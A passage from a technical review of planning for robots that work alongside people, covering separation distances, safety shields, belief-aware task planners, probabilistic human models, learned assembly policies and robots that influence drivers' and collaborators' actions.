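| Robot while braking | 1² ÷ (2 × 2.5) | 0.20 |
| Allowances | | 0.25 |
| **Total** | | **1.48** |

A controller usually needs the reverse calculation, from the current gap $d$ to the highest permitted speed. Solving for the robot's speed gives the formula that Parma and colleagues use,

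$$v_{\max} = \sqrt{v_h^2 + (a T_r)^2 - 2a(C - d)} \;-\; a T_r \;-\; v_h,$$

where $v_h$ is the person's speed, $a$ the robot's deceleration, $T_r$ the reaction time and $C$ the combined allowance. With the person 1 metre away, the arm may approach at about 0.56 metres per second. At 0.49 metres it has to stand still.

The person's movement accounts for more than half of the 1.48 metres, assuming they walk straight at the robot. The calculation does not cover someone who runs at it. So the physical worst case also depends on a judgement about how people behave, and designers vary that judgement. *Distributed Virtual Model Control for Scalable Human-Robot Collaboration in Shared Workspace* assumes a speed of only 0.8 metres per second because its workspace is small. At that speed, with the other settings unchanged, the 1.48 metres would shrink to 1.04.

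The robot's own behaviour can be just as hard to bound. How long a humanoid robot takes to stop depends on how it balances and where it is in its stride, and the robot may be walking towards the person. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* therefore bases its distance bound on the slowest measured stop and does not call the bound certified.

Many factory cells apply the rule through fixed zones. In the cells studied in *Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells* (2026), a laser scanner monitors an inner protective field and an outer warning field. The robot runs at normal speed while both are clear, slows in proportion to how far someone has crossed the outer field, and stops when they enter the inner one.

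A robot that must always keep a minimum distance from people can't hand anyone a tool. The standards therefore also allow power and force limiting, which permits contact while the robot is moving. *Reactive and Safety-Aware Path Replanning for Collaborative Applications* (2025) describes how to convert a limit on the energy transferred in a collision into a limit on the robot's speed.

### Counting on people to brake

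A worst-case model that allows every possible manoeuvre is close to useless on a road, because a self-driving car would need an enormous gap on every side to be safe from a driver who was trying to hit it. Planners for cars therefore account only for the worst that a responsible driver might do.

Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua proposed one such restriction, Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, in 2017. As Inala and colleagues describe it, the designer specifies which actions are acceptable for the self-driving car in each kind of traffic situation, and is responsible for ensuring that those actions are safe. Inala and colleagues object that nobody can write such rules for every situation on an open road, and that the original proposal formally defines rules for only a few situations, such as changing lanes.

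Inala and colleagues ask the designer for less. Instead of listing everything the car may do, the designer names a backup action for the car and a set of backup actions for the person, such as braking at no less than some minimum rate while steering within 18 degrees of straight ahead. The model then assumes that:

- the person puts avoiding a collision above everything else;
- the person allows for the possibility that the car will take its own backup action, which is to brake gradually without turning;
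- a person who can no longer be sure of avoiding a collision takes one of their backup actions.

Otherwise the person may do as they like. A shield, which is software that overrides another controller when a safety check fails, enforces safety under these assumptions. Before each step, it computes ranges that contain every position, speed and heading the two vehicles could reach if the car took the proposed action once and then braked, while the person responded with any combination of backup actions. If none of these ranges includes a collision and both vehicles end at rest, the car takes the proposed action. If not, it brakes, which the previous check has already shown to be safe.

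The researchers tested the shield in simulated merging, crossing and left-turn tasks, on top of a controller that ignored other drivers. With simulated drivers, the shielded car was always safe, and it reached its goal much sooner than a car with a conventional controller that predicted other drivers' movements and tried to avoid them. Then 18 people drove the other car from a keyboard, with instructions to put safety first but try to get ahead of the robot. With these drivers, the shielded car was still faster than the conventional one but somewhat less safe.

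Inala and colleagues had tuned the shield to be as aggressive as the simulated drivers allowed, and they expect more cautious settings to make it safe with real drivers. That is plausible, and people at a keyboard, who cannot get hurt, may well take risks they would avoid in traffic. But the result shows that the safety proof may not hold for real drivers, because it covers only people who brake at least as hard as the designer assumed. Choosing that braking rate again requires knowledge about people.

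### A safety layer beneath a plan for the user

A shield does not care how the controller above it chooses actions, so a designer can combine a pessimistic safety layer with an accommodating plan. Thumm, Agia and colleagues (2024), in *Text2Interaction*, do this for a robot arm that hands over tools. Suppose a user asks for a screwdriver with the handle towards them. A large language model turns the request into a sequence of skills, a set of short programs that score how well each motion suits the user, and a choice of settings for the safety controller. The planner then looks for the motions that maximise

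$$\prod_{t} F_t\, Q_t,$$

where $F_t$ is the estimated probability that step $t$ satisfies the user and $Q_t$ the estimated probability that the robot can carry it out. Because the terms are multiplied, a motion that would delight the user but almost certainly fail scores close to zero. Adding them up, as many earlier systems do, can let such a motion win.

Protection from injury comes from a controller that runs beneath the plan and does not depend on this score. The controller follows ISO 10218-2 and ISO/TS 15066 and has three modes. The first stops the robot completely before any contact can occur, the second permits contact at low speed, and the third keeps contact forces low by letting the arm yield. The language model can select a mode and one of several predefined groups of settings, but it cannot rewrite the controller. If the model misinterprets the request, the robot may hand the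 user the screwdriver the wrong way round, but the limits on its motion still apply.

However, the layers partly depend on each other. Thumm and colleagues consider a user who does not want the tip of the screwdriver to hit them. With the strict stopping mode, the tip can point at the user for most of the movement, because the robot will stop before the tip reaches them. With a mode that permits contact, the plan has to keep the tip turned away. This shifts part of the protection from a verified controller to a scoring program that a language model has just written.

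In a study with 18 participants, 94% preferred this system to one that planned only for success, and 83% agreed that it took their preferences into account. Participants could choose from three groups of safety settings. Half chose the intermediate group and half the fastest, which limits the speed at contact to 20 centimetres per second. Nobody chose the beginner's settings, which limit it to 5. The lower layer's worst-case planning did not spoil the interaction for these users, but 16 of the 18 had worked with robots before, so newcomers might choose differently.

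### Why a safe robot may never finish

All these safety layers fall back on stopping, which guarantees safety but not liveness, the property that the robot eventually makes progress. In the proof by Inala and colleagues, even a car that never sets off counts as safe. A factory robot stays stopped for as long as an operator is in its cell's protective field. In the extreme case, which roboticists call the freezing robot problem, a robot surrounded by people finds no safe motion.

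Parma and colleagues measured how much work can be lost before that point. They simulated an arm doing a repetitive pick-and-place job for 15,000 seconds near a person, whose movements came from recordings. With conventional separation monitoring, which can slow the arm but never move it off its path, the arm completed 41 laps, or about one every six minutes. With a controller that used the person's measured acceleration and could steer the arm around them, it completed 994, or about one every 15 seconds, though it took large detours. Much of the loss therefore came from the conventional method rather than from the need to keep the person safe. The second controller still can't guarantee that the arm will finish its job, because a person can stand where it needs to go.

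A designer can at least choose a better place for the robot to wait. Inala and colleagues gave their car a different backup action for a junction, so that it drove clear before braking. The car never stopped in the middle of the junction, and its journeys took only slightly longer. But it can still wait indefinitely, because the rule only changes where it stops.

Putting a winning strategy on top of the safety layer does not necessarily make a robot both safe and certain to finish. In the cup-stacking game, the person can interfere only by moving cups, and the robot's action succeeds whenever they pass. But if the person rests a hand beside the pyramid, the safety layer keeps the arm still, even though they have moved no cup and used none of their five interventions. The designer could add "stand in the way" to the human moves, but would then need to limit how long it can last. To guarantee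 a finished pyramid within the person's reach, the planner has to assume that they will eventually take their hand away.

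## Predicting a person who cannot be controlled

Assuming that a person will eventually take their hand away is a weak prediction, and stronger ones are often available. For example, someone cooking pasta may salt the water now or later, but they are unlikely to hide the pot. A planner can use such knowledge without giving the person instructions. It still controls only the robot's strategy $s$, but it no longer has to prepare for every move the person could physically make. It can prepare for fewer human strategies $t$, or weigh them by how likely they are.

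### A vacuum cleaner that waits to see

An early planner of this kind ran a robotic vacuum cleaner in a flat with one resident. The robot had to clean every dirty room, return to its charging station and never be in the same room as the resident. In *A Human-Aware Robot Task Planner*, Cirillo, Karlsson and Saffiotti (2009) call the robot controllable and the resident uncontrollable, and contrast their method with the shared plans of Montreuil and colleagues.

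The planner represents the resident with a set of possible agendas, each a list of actions with durations, such as breakfast in the kitchen followed by a rest in the living room. A separate program uses sensors in the flat to estimate which of the agendas written in advance the resident may be following. For each action the robot could take, the planner advances every possible agenda by that action's duration to predict where the resident would be under each one. Agendas can also create work for the robot. For example, breakfast leaves the kitchen dirty.

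The planner outputs a policy as a graph whose nodes are robot actions and whose edges are observations. After each action, the robot follows the edge that matches what its sensors detected. The planner scores a policy by the cleaning goals it achieves on average, weighted by their importance. It rejects any policy that would break the rule about sharing a room under any agenda that is still possible, however improbable. This guarantees that the robot won't disturb the resident by breaking that rule, as long as the resident follows one of the listed agendas.

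In one illustrative run in a real flat, the resident followed one of six agendas from 8 am to 1 pm. The sensors narrowed these to two very similar ones, and the policy needed only one branch, which depended on whether the resident had finished relaxing by a certain time. The robot took the right branch. In simulated problems of about the same size, planning took a few seconds, which is fast enough for a schedule measured in minutes. If later sensor readings suggest other agendas, the robot stops and the planner computes a new policy.

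This model assumes that the resident never responds to the robot. That seems fine for a vacuum cleaner that keeps out of the way, but it is inadequate for two agents cooking dinner together.

### A branch for every sensible choice

HATP/EHDA, the successor to the LAAS planner HATP, handles shared tasks. EHDA stands for "emulating human decisions and actions". *A Human-Aware Task Planner Explicitly Reasoning About Human and Robot Decision* presents the basic idea of searching the task networks of both the human and the robot while treating only the robot as controllable.

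HATP runs one search that assigns actions to everyone. HATP/EHDA keeps separate models of the robot and the person, each with its own task list, beliefs and recipes for breaking down tasks. Both models are inside the robot, so the "person" in the search is the robot's estimate of the real person.

The search alternates between the two agents:

- On the robot's turn, the planner breaks down the robot's remaining tasks until it reaches the actions the robot could take next. It is free to choose among these.
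- On the person's turn, it breaks down the person's remaining tasks, using what the person believes, and lists every action that could come next. It cannot choose here, so it opens a branch for each.

An agent waits when it has no possible action and idles when it has nothing left to do. Once the planner has built the whole tree, it selects an action for each of the robot's turns, taking social costs into account as HATP does. In the resulting robot policy, every branch ends with the task complete.

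The planner still plans for the worst case, but over far fewer behaviours. It solves something close to $\min_s \max_{t \in T} \mathrm{Val}(s,t)$, where $T$ contains only the strategies that the person's recipes and beliefs allow. An unrestricted adversary could keep pouring the water away, which would leave the robot with no winning strategy. The model excludes that behaviour because no recipe for pasta includes it, so the planner can find a policy.

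### The missing salt

The person's beliefs matter because people leave the room. In Favier and colleagues' example, the cook leaves to fetch the pasta. In the full version, the robot also has to clean the counter, and the cook can pour the pasta in only once the stove is on and the water is salted.

The original HATP/EHDA updated both agents' beliefs after every action, as if everyone saw everything. Favier and colleagues divide facts into two kinds. Anyone in the kitchen can see whether the stove is on. Nobody can see salt in water, so the person knows about it only if they added it or were present when the robot did. After each step, the planner updates the person's beliefs in this order:

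1. If the person performed the action, or was in the same place as the robot when it acted, they learn the action's effects.
2. They learn every visible fact about the place they are in.

Everything else they believe stays as it was, whether or not it is still true.

Many false beliefs do no harm. Write $\mathrm{ref}(A,B)$ for the set of actions the person might take next, given remaining tasks $A$ and beliefs $B$. A false belief is relevant if

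$$\mathrm{ref}(A_H, B_H) \neq \mathrm{ref}(A_H, B_R),$$

where $A_H$ are the person's remaining tasks, $B_H$ is what the person believes and $B_R$ is what the robot knows to be true. In other words, it is relevant if the person would have different options once they knew the truth. It also counts as relevant if one of their actions would have a different effect from the one they expect.

The policy for the pasta task has three branches:

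- The person salts the water before leaving, and the robot turns the stove on while they are still there. It then cleans the counter while they are away. They come back unaware that the counter is clean, but this makes no difference to anything they will do, so the robot says nothing.
- The person leaves straight away. The robot turns on the stove and adds the salt. When the person returns, they can see that the stove is on, but they might salt the water a second time. The robot tells them about the salt.
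- The person leaves straight away and the robot turns on the stove, but it holds the salt back until they return. They see it go in, and the robot has no need to speak.

If the person leaves first, the robot can choose between speaking and delaying. To decide what to say, the planner tries correcting one fact, then two, and so on, and stops when no relevant false belief remains, so the robot does not also report on the counter.

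In *Robust Planning for Human-Robot Joint Tasks*, Favier, Shekhar and Alami (2022) compared an earlier version of this method with the original planner on cooking and box-packing tasks. The original planner found a workable plan for 21.8% of the starting situations. In about four fifths of its failures, the plan included an impossible action, such as picking up pasta that was no longer there. In the rest, the plan stalled, for instance because the person was waiting for the robot to add salt that was already in the pot.

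The later evaluation by Favier and colleagues added a car-maintenance task and covered 1,536 problems. The original planner solved 18.7% of them and the new one solved them all. That gap mostly reflects how they built the test, since the person started with a false belief in 87.5% of the problems and the original planner was not designed for this. A more informative result is that only 72.6% of the new plans had the robot say anything, and this fell to 68.1% when it could also delay actions without keeping the person waiting. No people took part, so a plan succeeded if it worked for the person in the model.

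A related planner has some support from a study with real users. *Integrating Field of View in Human-Aware Collaborative Planning* (Hsu, Defranco and colleagues, 2025) gives the modelled person a 120-degree field of view and assumes that they register an object after it has been in view for three time steps. The robot doesn't speak, but it may take a detour so that the person sees it carrying an onion. In the study, 27 people played a cooking game in which everything outside their view was black. In one kitchen layout, they interrupted their own actions less often than with a robot that assumed they could see everything, and they knew more about the state of the kitchen. In a layout with a central island, the study found no significant difference, probably because people could see most of the room anyway. A drawback of informing people this way is that participants sometimes found the robot's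 movements confusing.

### A person who wonders what the robot did

The returning cook in the pasta example believes that anything they cannot see is unchanged, but a real colleague would suspect that the robot had done some work in the meantime. Shekhar and colleagues extend HATP/EHDA with a third model, which describes what the person expects of the robot. The planner uses this model to track every situation the person would consider possible.

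In their example, a red cube lies on the main table and a white one on another table. Cubes from different tables have to go into different boxes. While the person is away fetching the white cube, the robot puts the red one into the first box. As far as the person knows, the red cube could be on the table, in the robot's gripper, in the first box or in the second. When they come back, they see that the table and the gripper are empty, so the cube must be in one of the two boxes.

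If the boxes are transparent, the person can tell which is which by looking. If they are opaque, the person cannot continue without more information, because the planner assumes that people take an action only when it can be done in every situation they still consider possible. The plan then has the person ask or the robot volunteer the information. With a third cube, the robot can instead keep one cube back from the main table and place it in front of the person, which shows them which box is which.

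This takes a lot of computation because the number of possibilities grows roughly as $m^K$, where $m$ is the number of options the robot has at each step and $K$ is the maximum number of actions it can take while the person is away. With three cubes and opaque boxes, planning took about 16 minutes for $K = 2$ and about three and a half hours for $K = 4$. The planner does this work before the task starts, but Shekhar and colleagues still recommend it only for short face-to-face interactions.

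### Adding probabilities

A tree of possible choices doesn't show which choices are common. If 99 cooks in 100 fetch the pasta first, HATP/EHDA plans just as thoroughly for the one who doesn't. With probabilities, a robot can accept a small risk in return for a large benefit.

Wells, Kingston and colleagues (2021), in *Finite-Horizon Synthesis for Probabilistic Manipulation Domains*, do this for the block-moving tasks of the adversarial planners. They start with two distributions. $P_r(s' \mid s, a_r)$ gives the outcomes of the robot's action when nobody interferes, including failed grasps. $P_h(a_h \mid s)$ gives the probability of each human action in state $s$, including the option of doing nothing, written here as $\varnothing$. As in the adversarial games, any human move interrupts the robot. The two distributions then merge into one:

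$$P(s' \mid s, a_r) = P_h(\varnothing \mid s)\,P_r(s' \mid s, a_r) + \sum_{a_h \neq \varnothing} P_h(a_h \mid s)\,\mathbf{1}[a_h(s) = s'].$$

The last factor is 1 if the human action leads to $s'$ and 0 otherwise. In one of their examples, the person does nothing with probability 40%, and an undisturbed grasp works 90% of the time. The robot therefore grasps the block with probability 36% and fails to grasp it with probability 4%. In the remaining 60% of cases, the person has moved something first.

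The merged model is an ordinary MDP in which the person's actions affect only the transition probabilities. Existing software can find the policy with the highest probability of completing the task. The designer no longer has to cap the number of interventions, because a long run of them is possible but improbable. For a six-block task, this method took about 520 seconds, compared with about 660 for the adversarial version with a cap of three human moves.

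The robot can also plan for the person to help. In one experiment, it picked up the top block of an arch before the supports were ready, because the person was likely to help according to the model. Without that help, the robot would have had to put the block down and finish the supports itself. The policy had an 80% chance of success. Software that searches for a winning strategy would have reported that none exists, as it does whenever the best chance of success is below 100%.

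### The arch game with a probability

Let $p$ be the probability that the person intervenes if the robot builds near them. The average cost of building there is

$$(1-p)\cdot 1 + p \cdot 7 = 1 + 6p,$$

and building out of reach always costs 5. The near side is cheaper on average when $1 + 6p < 5$, which means when $p$ is below two thirds. If people intervene in one job out of a thousand, the average is 1.006.

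The robot in this game must choose a side before it knows what the person will do. With a perfect prediction, it would know which case it faced before choosing, as Cirillo and colleagues' robot does by waiting for an observation. It would then build near people who leave the blocks alone and out of reach of the others, at an average cost of $(1-p)\cdot 1 + p\cdot 5 = 1 + 4p$.

| Probability of intervention | Build near | Build out of reach | Predict perfectly, then choose |
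| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1 | 5 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 1.6 | 5 | 1.4 |
| 0.5 | 4 | 5 | 3 |
| 2/3 | 5 | 5 | 3.67 |
| 0.9 | 6.4 | 5 | 4.6 |

Perfect prediction saves the most, about 1.33 units, when $p$ is exactly two thirds. At that value, a robot without a prediction has no reason to prefer either side. When people nearly always behave the same way, the robot gains little by watching them first.

A robot's caution depends on its objective as well as its model of the person. The threshold of two thirds holds only for a robot that minimises average energy. Suppose the robot instead maximises its chance of finishing within an energy budget of 6 units. Building near the person then succeeds with probability $1-p$, while building out of reach always succeeds, so the robot builds out of reach for any $p$ above zero. It makes the same choice as the adversarial planner, even though its model of the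 person is probabilistic.

### Tired operators and stubborn ones

The probabilities so far have described what the person chooses to do, but they can also describe how well the person does it. In *Controller Synthesis for Autonomous Systems Interacting with Human Operators*, Feng, Wiltsche and colleagues (2015) studied a drone that watches a road network. According to *Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems* (2023), a remote operator steers the drone's sensors to photograph targets and can also affect some of the piloting. The operator gets a good image with probability $p_l(k)$ under a low workload and $p_h(k)$ under a high workload, where $k$ measures fatigue. Both functions also depend on the operator's proficiency. The aim was to find out how these human limits change the best flight plan.

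As a made-up example, suppose the drone circles each target until it has a good image. A fresh operator who succeeds 90% of the time needs an average of 1.1 attempts per target, and a tired one who succeeds half the time needs 2. With the tired operator, a longer road with fewer targets can therefore be quicker. This model represents the person as a component with a known error rate, and the planner can adapt the mission to that rate.

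An operator who influences the route makes choices, and fixed probabilities describe choices poorly. *Synthesis of Human-in-the-Loop Control Protocols for Autonomous Systems* (Feng, Wiltsche and colleagues, 2016), the journal version, used PRISM, a program that solves Markov decision processes (MDPs), and PRISM-games, which extends it to models with more than one player.

Muvvala and colleagues use PRISM-games to apply stochastic games to robots that move blocks. The value of each state is now the probability of completing the task. On the robot's turn, the calculation uses the action with the highest average value over its possible outcomes, and on the person's turn, the action with the lowest. The person is therefore still treated as hostile, but chance affects the results of their choices.

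The main gain is a better replacement for the cap on interventions, which made the robot expect no more after the thirtieth. Muvvala and colleagues offer two alternatives. In the first, the designer fixes a ratio, such as one human action for every two robot actions, and counters that reset at each change of turn prevent either side from saving up moves. In the second, the designer gives each intervention some probability of being the last. If that probability is 0.2, people intervene five times on average, and the chance of more than thirty interventions is $0.8^{30}$, or about one in 800. After the thirtieth, the robot still gives another intervention a probability of 80%. This is much more sensible than being certain that the person has finished, but the robot still does not learn that this person is unusually persistent.

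They also let the person hold on to a block, assuming that the person will eventually give it back. This is the same kind of concession as assuming that the hand will eventually leave the pyramid.

### Robots without a model of the person

Some recent robots have no separate model of the person. A vision-language-action model is a neural network that turns camera images and a written instruction into robot movements, and developers train it on recordings of people operating a robot. In *Learning to Assist*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) adapted one of these networks, π0.5, to assembly work with a person. They trained it on 100 demonstrations in which one person sat at the table and another operated the arm. They did not list the person's possible actions or assign probabilities to them. When someone holds out a hand, the images resemble moments in the demonstrations when the operator handed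 something over, so the network outputs the movements for a handover.

The network outputs 16 movement steps at a time. The robot carries out some of them before it computes a new sequence from fresh images, and the number it carries out is called the execution horizon. Ten steps cover one second of the demonstrations. A longer horizon gives smoother movement, but the robot goes longer without responding to the person.

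It also makes the robot start too early. Suppose a recording shows the operator waiting with a screwdriver for one second and then handing it over. A 16-step sequence that begins during the wait already contains the start of the handover, although nothing in the images at that moment indicates that one is due. The network therefore learns to move before the person is ready. Xu and colleagues call this problem action leakage. In their test, a collaborator sat still for five minutes, and a robot that carried out all 16 steps made 2.8 unwanted handovers on average.

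Their remedy steers the arm without changing the trained network. When the arm is near a position where it waited in the demonstrations, the software generates 16 candidate sequences, favours those that stay close to that position and gently pulls the arm back towards it. With this steering, the unwanted handovers at 16 steps disappeared.

In the user study, 16 people each assembled a radio with the robot twice, once with a horizon of 4 steps and once with a horizon of 12 steps and steering. Everyone finished both times. With the longer horizon, the work went faster and the robot had fewer failures that required a reset. But it also made more small mistakes, such as having to grasp something again, and bumped people's hands eight times, compared with once at 4 steps. Eleven of the 16 preferred the longer horizon, mostly because it felt smoother and faster, while the other five found the shorter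 one more accurate.

The study does not isolate the effect of commitment, because the two versions differed in steering as well as in horizon. The questionnaires showed no significant difference in workload, usability or fluency, and both versions scored below average for usability, perhaps because the robot failed about once per assembly. Still, these users did better with a robot that committed itself for about a second of demonstrated movement, provided that it had learned to wait first. This goes against the intuition that a robot near people should always reconsider as often as possible.

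### Where the model comes from

A standing objection to predictive planning is that someone has to supply a description of the person. An adversarial planner needs only the set of possible moves, but a predictive planner also needs a description of which moves people actually make, and the quality of its plan depends on that description.

HATP/EHDA takes the person's recipes as given, so its tree has no branch for an action that nobody thought of. In its defense, it needs no probabilities, and whoever writes the robot's half of a shared task arguably has to understand the person's half anyway. Favier and colleagues also point to work in which experts supply such knowledge or software learns it from demonstrations. Cirillo and colleagues wrote their agendas by hand too, but they treat the recognition program as a replaceable part and rely on replanning when its estimate changes.

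Wells and colleagues acknowledge that modelling people is difficult and that they simply assume a probability distribution. Others use data. Muvvala and colleagues would estimate general likelihoods from past observations of many people, so that the robot needs no information about the particular person it is working with. The drone model builds on research showing that accuracy in vigilance tasks drops with lower proficiency and higher workload. Elfar, Zhu and colleagues, in *Security-Aware Synthesis of Human-UAV Protocols*, ran experiments to identify the strategies operators use to check a drone's reported location. *Synthesis of Provably Correct Autonomy Protocols for Shared Control* (2019) describes recording a user's commands in a simulator and inferring a strategy from them with inverse reinforcement learning, which looks for the goals that best explain someone's behaviour. More recordings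 can refine this strategy.

How much data is enough depends on the decision. In the arch game, the robot only needs to know whether $p$ is above or below two thirds. Suppose people intervened in 4 of 20 similar jobs. If the true probability were two thirds or more, fewer than one in ten thousand such samples would contain four or fewer interventions, so 20 jobs are enough. Estimation is much harder for a real manipulation task, because $P_h$ must include a distribution for every state, and the robot version of the arch game had 48,843 states. Designers therefore have to assume that people behave alike in similar states, which is again a judgement about people.

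The learned policies have no explicit model of the person, but they still learn an implicit one from the demonstrations. Xu and colleagues trained versions of their network on between 20 and 100 recordings of the radio task. With 20, the network made no errors in handling the parts, but it needed up to 60 to hand things over reliably, probably because its earlier general training had included no work with people. When the robot bumped a participant's hand in the user study, the participant had usually reached out higher than the people in the recordings had, and near the edge of the camera's view.

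## Influencing what the person does

Most of the predictive planners described so far don't account for the person's reactions to the robot. But drivers brake when a car starts to merge in front of them, and people assembling a part adjust when their robot helper does something unexpected. Dragan (2017), in *Robot Planning with Mathematical Models of Human State and Action*, uses both examples to argue that robots should account for such reactions when planning.

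On this view, the person is partly controllable. The robot chooses its own actions directly, and through them it indirectly affects the person's. Engineers call a system underactuated when the controller can drive only some of its movements directly, and Dragan applies the term to the robot and the person together. In the notation of the arch game, the planner computes

$$\min_s \mathrm{Val}(s, t^*(s)),$$

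where $t^*(s)$ is the strategy with which the person responds to the robot's strategy $s$.

In a made-up extension of the arch game, the person takes blocks from the near side only because they need one for a task of their own. The robot can use 1 extra unit of energy to leave a spare block beside them.

| What the robot does | How the person responds | Energy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Builds near the person | Takes a block from the arch | 7 |
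| Leaves a spare block and builds near the person | Takes the spare block | 2 |
| Builds out of reach | Cannot intervene | 5 |

The robot leaves the spare block. A planner with a fixed probability of intervention would never do this, because in its model the spare block takes energy and changes nothing. But the new plan depends on knowing why people take blocks. If this person just wants the near side clear, they intervene anyway, and the total of 8 exceeds the robot's budget of 7.

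### A game that nobody solves directly

Dragan's general formulation gives both agents aims. At each step, the robot takes action $u_R$, the person takes action $u_H$, and they receive the rewards

$$r_R(x, u_R, u_H; \theta_R) \quad\text{and}\quad r_H(x, u_R, u_H; \theta_H).$$

Here $x$ is the state of the world, the robot and the person, and the parameters $\theta_R$ and $\theta_H$ describe each agent's objectives. Each agent's reward depends on both agents' actions, and an agent may not know the other's parameters. Each agent tries to maximise its total reward over the interaction, $R_R$ for the robot and $R_H$ for the person.

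Solving this game exactly is computationally intractable. When the robot's and the person's rewards differ, the game also has many equilibria, meaning pairs of strategies where neither agent gains by changing its strategy alone, and the robot cannot tell which one the person has in mind. Dragan adds that people don't make everyday decisions by solving games. In practice, designers therefore have to choose a simplification.

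If the robot assumes that it and the person share a reward and both know this, the game becomes the controllable model again, with its joint plan. Dragan reports an online study in which 234 people worked with a robot avatar to visit a set of targets as quickly as possible. Teams finished significantly faster when the robot recomputed the joint plan after each target the person reached than when it kept to the original plan. A robot that inferred the person's next target and replanned before they got there did better still. This supports the argument made in defence of HATP that a cooperative plan is a good default if the robot keeps revising it, at least in a game where a wrong guess wastes only a little time.

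In a more realistic model, the collaborator is short-sighted. Someone taking a mug from a robot tends to grasp it in whatever way is comfortable at that moment, even if they then have to twist their arm to put it on a shelf. The robot can change what the person does, without giving instructions, by holding the mug so that the comfortable grasp also works well at the shelf.

On a road, the car and the other drivers want different things. Dragan's simplification for this case is that the other driver takes the car's plan as given and does what is best for themselves:

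$$u_H^*(u_R) = \arg\max_{u_H} R_H(x_0, u_R, u_H).$$

In this formula, $x_0$ is the current state, and $u_R$ and $u_H$ now stand for whole sequences of actions. The car then looks for the plan that maximises its own reward, taking that response into account. Game theorists call this a Stackelberg game, in which a leader commits to a plan and a follower responds.

### Planning through another driver's reaction

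In *Planning for Autonomous Cars that Leverage Effects on Human Actions*, Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues (2016) applied this principle to a simulated car. A traditional self-driving car predicts where other drivers will go and stays out of their way, which can leave it waiting indefinitely.

The car first needs an estimate of what drivers want. *Safe and Interactive Autonomy* (Sadigh, 2017), which gives the method in full, models the driver's reward as a weighted sum of five features: distance from the edges of the road, distance from the middle of the lane, speed, heading, and closeness to the other car. Sadigh recorded one person driving in a simulator among cars that followed fixed routes, then used inverse reinforcement learning to find the weights that made this driving most likely. The method assumes that drivers choose actions with a higher reward more often.

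The car plans over a short horizon:

1. It starts with a candidate plan $u_R$.
2. It computes the driver's best response $u_H^*(u_R)$, assuming that the driver can tell what the car is about to do.
3. It works out how a small change to the plan would affect its own reward, including the effect through the driver's response, and adjusts the plan accordingly.
4. It repeats the second and third steps until the plan stops improving, carries out the first action, and plans again from the new situation.

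The third step uses the derivative

$$\frac{d R_R}{d u_R} = \frac{\partial R_R}{\partial u_R} + \frac{\partial R_R}{\partial u_H}\,\frac{\partial u_H^*}{\partial u_R}.$$

The first term is the direct effect of the car's actions, and the second is their effect through the driver. A car that treats other drivers as moving obstacles effectively sets the second term to zero.

No formula gives $u_H^*$ directly, but Sadigh obtains its derivative from the fact that the slope of the driver's reward is zero at the driver's best response. If the car's plan changes slightly, the driver's actions have to shift by just enough to bring the slope back to zero, which gives

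$$\frac{\partial u_H^*}{\partial u_R} = -\left[\frac{\partial^2 R_H}{\partial u_H^2}\right]^{-1} \frac{\partial^2 R_H}{\partial u_H\,\partial u_R}.$$

Sadigh tested the car in three scenarios with 10 licensed drivers, who used a steering wheel and pedals in a simple simulator. In the control runs, the car's reward covered only avoiding collisions and driving fast. In the other runs, Sadigh added a reward for a particular effect on the person:

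- **Slowing down.** The car merged in front of the person. They drove significantly slower than in the control runs, where they kept speeding up.
- **Changing lanes.** The car blocked two lanes, and people moved significantly further to the left or to the right, depending on which side the reward favoured.
- **Going first at an intersection.** The car backed up slightly, and significantly more people crossed before it.

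The car's reversing came out of the optimisation, because moving back makes it safer for the other driver to go. Nobody had programmed it to reverse as a signal.

The effects were far too large to be due to chance, though real drivers didn't respond exactly as the model predicted. More surprisingly, a reward learned from one person's driving worked on ten others. Perhaps most drivers react similarly to a car cutting in. But these were short encounters in a simulator, with one human driver at a time, and Sadigh expects the model to fail against adversarial drivers.

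A car can also act to find out what kind of driver it faces. *Planning for cars that coordinate with people* (Sadigh, Landolfi and colleagues, 2018) adds a reward for information to the car's objective. The car then edges towards another driver's lane, because an attentive driver will brake and a distracted one will carry on. This identified drivers' styles significantly better than passive observation.

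### Insisting only with people who will switch

A person and a robot may share a goal but disagree about how to reach it. In *Human-robot mutual adaptation in collaborative tasks*, Nikolaidis, Hsu and Srinivasa (2017) give the example of a person and a robot called HERB carrying a table through a door. HERB should preferably face the door so that its forward sensor has a clear view. A new partner doesn't know this and may start turning the table the other way.

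The robot could always insist on its own way, or always follow the person. Nikolaidis and colleagues have it decide according to the person's adaptability $\alpha$, the probability that they switch to the robot's way at the next step after seeing what the robot is doing. The robot cannot observe $\alpha$, so it keeps a belief about it, as in a POMDP. It starts with five equally likely values. If the person insists on their own way, an event with probability $1-\alpha$, the robot multiplies the probability of each value by $1-\alpha$ and rescales the results to add up to 1. Leaving out the small allowance the model makes for random actions, this gives:

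| Adaptability $\alpha$ | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| At the start | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| After the person insists once | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0 |
| After the person insists twice | 0.53 | 0.30 | 0.13 | 0.03 | 0 |

The average estimate falls from 0.5 to 0.25 and then to 0.17. The robot weighs this estimate against how much better its own way is and how much harm the delay does. It soon gives in to a stubborn partner but holds out with an adaptable one until they switch.

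The model also has to specify how much of the past people take into account. In a pilot with 30 participants, Nikolaidis and colleagues assumed that people considered only the previous step. In 23% of cases, the person and the robot kept switching at the same time, like two pedestrians dodging to the same side of a pavement. When the person went back to their original direction, the robot took this as a sign that they were adapting to it. The main experiment used the last three steps.

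In that experiment, 69 people carried the table in an online simulation by clicking buttons. Nikolaidis and colleagues started the table slightly turned so that most people would prefer the worse direction, and kept only the participants who did. Some participants worked with the mutually adaptive robot, and some with a robot that never switched to the person's preferred direction. A third group switched roles with their robot to teach it their preference.

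Of the people with the adaptive robot, 57% ended up doing the task the robot's way, compared with 26% of those who had trained their robot. They also rated the adaptive robot as significantly more trustworthy than the one that never gave in, though they were not significantly more satisfied. Their ratings of its trustworthiness and of the collaboration were no worse than those of the people who had trained their robot. So the adaptive robot could change people's minds without losing their trust, which a robot that always insisted could not do as well. However, the researchers had stipulated that HERB's way was better, so the result does not show that switching got the table out any faster.

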